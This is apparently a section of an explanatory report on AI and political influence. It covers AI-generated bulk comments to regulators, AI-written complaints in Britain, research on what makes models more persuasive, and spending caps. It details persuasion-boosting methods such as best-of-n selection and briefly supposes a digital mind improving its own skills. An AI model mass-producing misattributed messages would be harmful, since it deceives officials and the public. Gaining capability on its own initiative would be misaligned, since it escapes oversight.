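### Letters and comments in bulk

AI can also influence officials by sending them many messages, even if no single message is especially persuasive. In June 2025, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments, the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted seven to five against rules that would have phased out gas-powered appliances. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by GovTech, an AI-powered advocacy platform called CiviClick generated the comments.

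Campaigners quoted in CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California attorney general, LA district attorney to investigate* (2026) said that staff later contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written to the agency or did not know about the message. The campaigners did not know who had paid for the comments. Officials in North Carolina have reported similar denials in disputes over gas infrastructure. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Californian lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate.

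No one has shown that the emails changed the board's decision, and the same is true of the fake net neutrality comments of 2017. Planning Magazine describes the emails as having swayed the board, which is possible. The vote was seven to five, so one member changing sides would have produced a tie. We also can't tell from three denials how many of the 20,000 comments were false. Some may have come from residents who let the platform write for them, which is closer to signing a form letter than to fraud.

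The regulator serves more than 17 million people, so 20,000 comments is one for every 850 residents. Yet its spokesperson told Canary Media that the number was unusually high (*Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*). When so few people normally write to an agency, anyone who can generate messages cheaply can appear to speak for a large part of the public.

British officials are receiving a large volume of genuine correspondence. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report, describes complaints and legal challenges that people can produce in minutes with AI but staff take far longer to check. A caseworker in one MP's office said about half of its mail now involved some use of AI. An association of local government lawyers said most complaints had become ten times longer, and the longest known one was about 200 pages long. A union representing MPs' staff said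 caseloads in some offices had at least doubled.

Much of this mail concerns rubbish collection, parking fines, social care and planning applications, and the report gives no example of a decision it changed. The report does show that how much people write need not depend on their wealth, because anyone with a cheap chatbot can write a long letter. Long letters affect everyone who needs an answer, because a caseworker who can read 30,000 words a day gets through 100 letters of 300 words but only ten of 3,000. Some British bodies have responded by capping the length of complaints or requiring a template, and Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies.

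### Whether money buys a better persuader

A rich actor could try to buy greater persuasive skill by training a larger model or by improving its post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a huge body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 how much each would help.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
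| A hundred times more | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to supply facts | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The gains from scale are modest: spending a hundred times as much on computing would add about three points to a persuasive effect of around ten. Among commercial models, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness, and GPT-4o was more persuasive than two models they thought were considerably larger. Information about the listener also added little, which suggests that a detailed file on each voter is less valuable than many people fear. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were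 not clearly better than a generic one.

Cheap open models came close to expensive ones in persuasiveness. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, draft at least 12 versions of each reply, and trained a second model to choose the one it predicted would persuade the participant most. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. But the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o, so the whole system cost more than the small model alone and depended on a proprietary model.

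It also depended on 56,283 earlier conversations with volunteers. Collecting a similar number, at nine minutes each and £12 an hour, a rate used in the 2026 experiments, would cost about £100,000. The bus driver with $5,000 could not afford that, but a modest political party could, and anyone could use the result if the party published it.

The newer models that Chen and colleagues tested in November 2025 differed more in persuasiveness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 18.7 points and Grok 4 an effect of 11.8, though the estimates have wide margins of error. All four models in that experiment were publicly available, and they almost never refused to argue for their assigned side. Even a campaign with little money and little chance of winning can use such a system. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia in a race he is unlikely to win, used AI chatbots to text voters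 although he describes himself as "personally pretty against AI", according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

Even if everyone had equal access to the models, the developers who own them would still have unusual power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could decide which positions their models will argue for, and so favor one side even when both use the same system. A developer could also keep its most persuasive post-training for itself.

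### What a spending cap would restrain

A cap on campaign spending would limit how many people a chatbot reaches much more than how well it argues, because most of the money would go to finding people who reply. If a text costs 3 cents and one person in 110 replies, as in Wisconsin, a campaign spends $3.30 on texts for each conversation. A 14-minute conversation then costs 10 cents in computing for a chatbot, or $4.67 in wages for a canvasser earning $20 an hour. All the prices are assumptions.

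| Persuader | Conversations if the campaign must text voters first | Conversations if voters make contact themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Human canvasser | 125 | 214 |
| Chatbot | 294 | 10,000 |

If the campaign has to find voters to talk to, the chatbot can hold little more than twice as many conversations as the canvasser under the spending cap, because most of the money goes on text messages. If voters contact the chatbot themselves, it can hold nearly 50 times as many as the canvasser, and the cap hardly limits it. Counting computing as campaign spending would make little difference at these prices.

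An ordinary cap also wouldn't cover the cost of making the model more persuasive, because a developer would normally pay for that before the campaign and could describe it as product development. A digital mind that had improved its own skills would have no such cost to report during the election. The cap would also exclude comments to regulators, since it covers only spending on elections.
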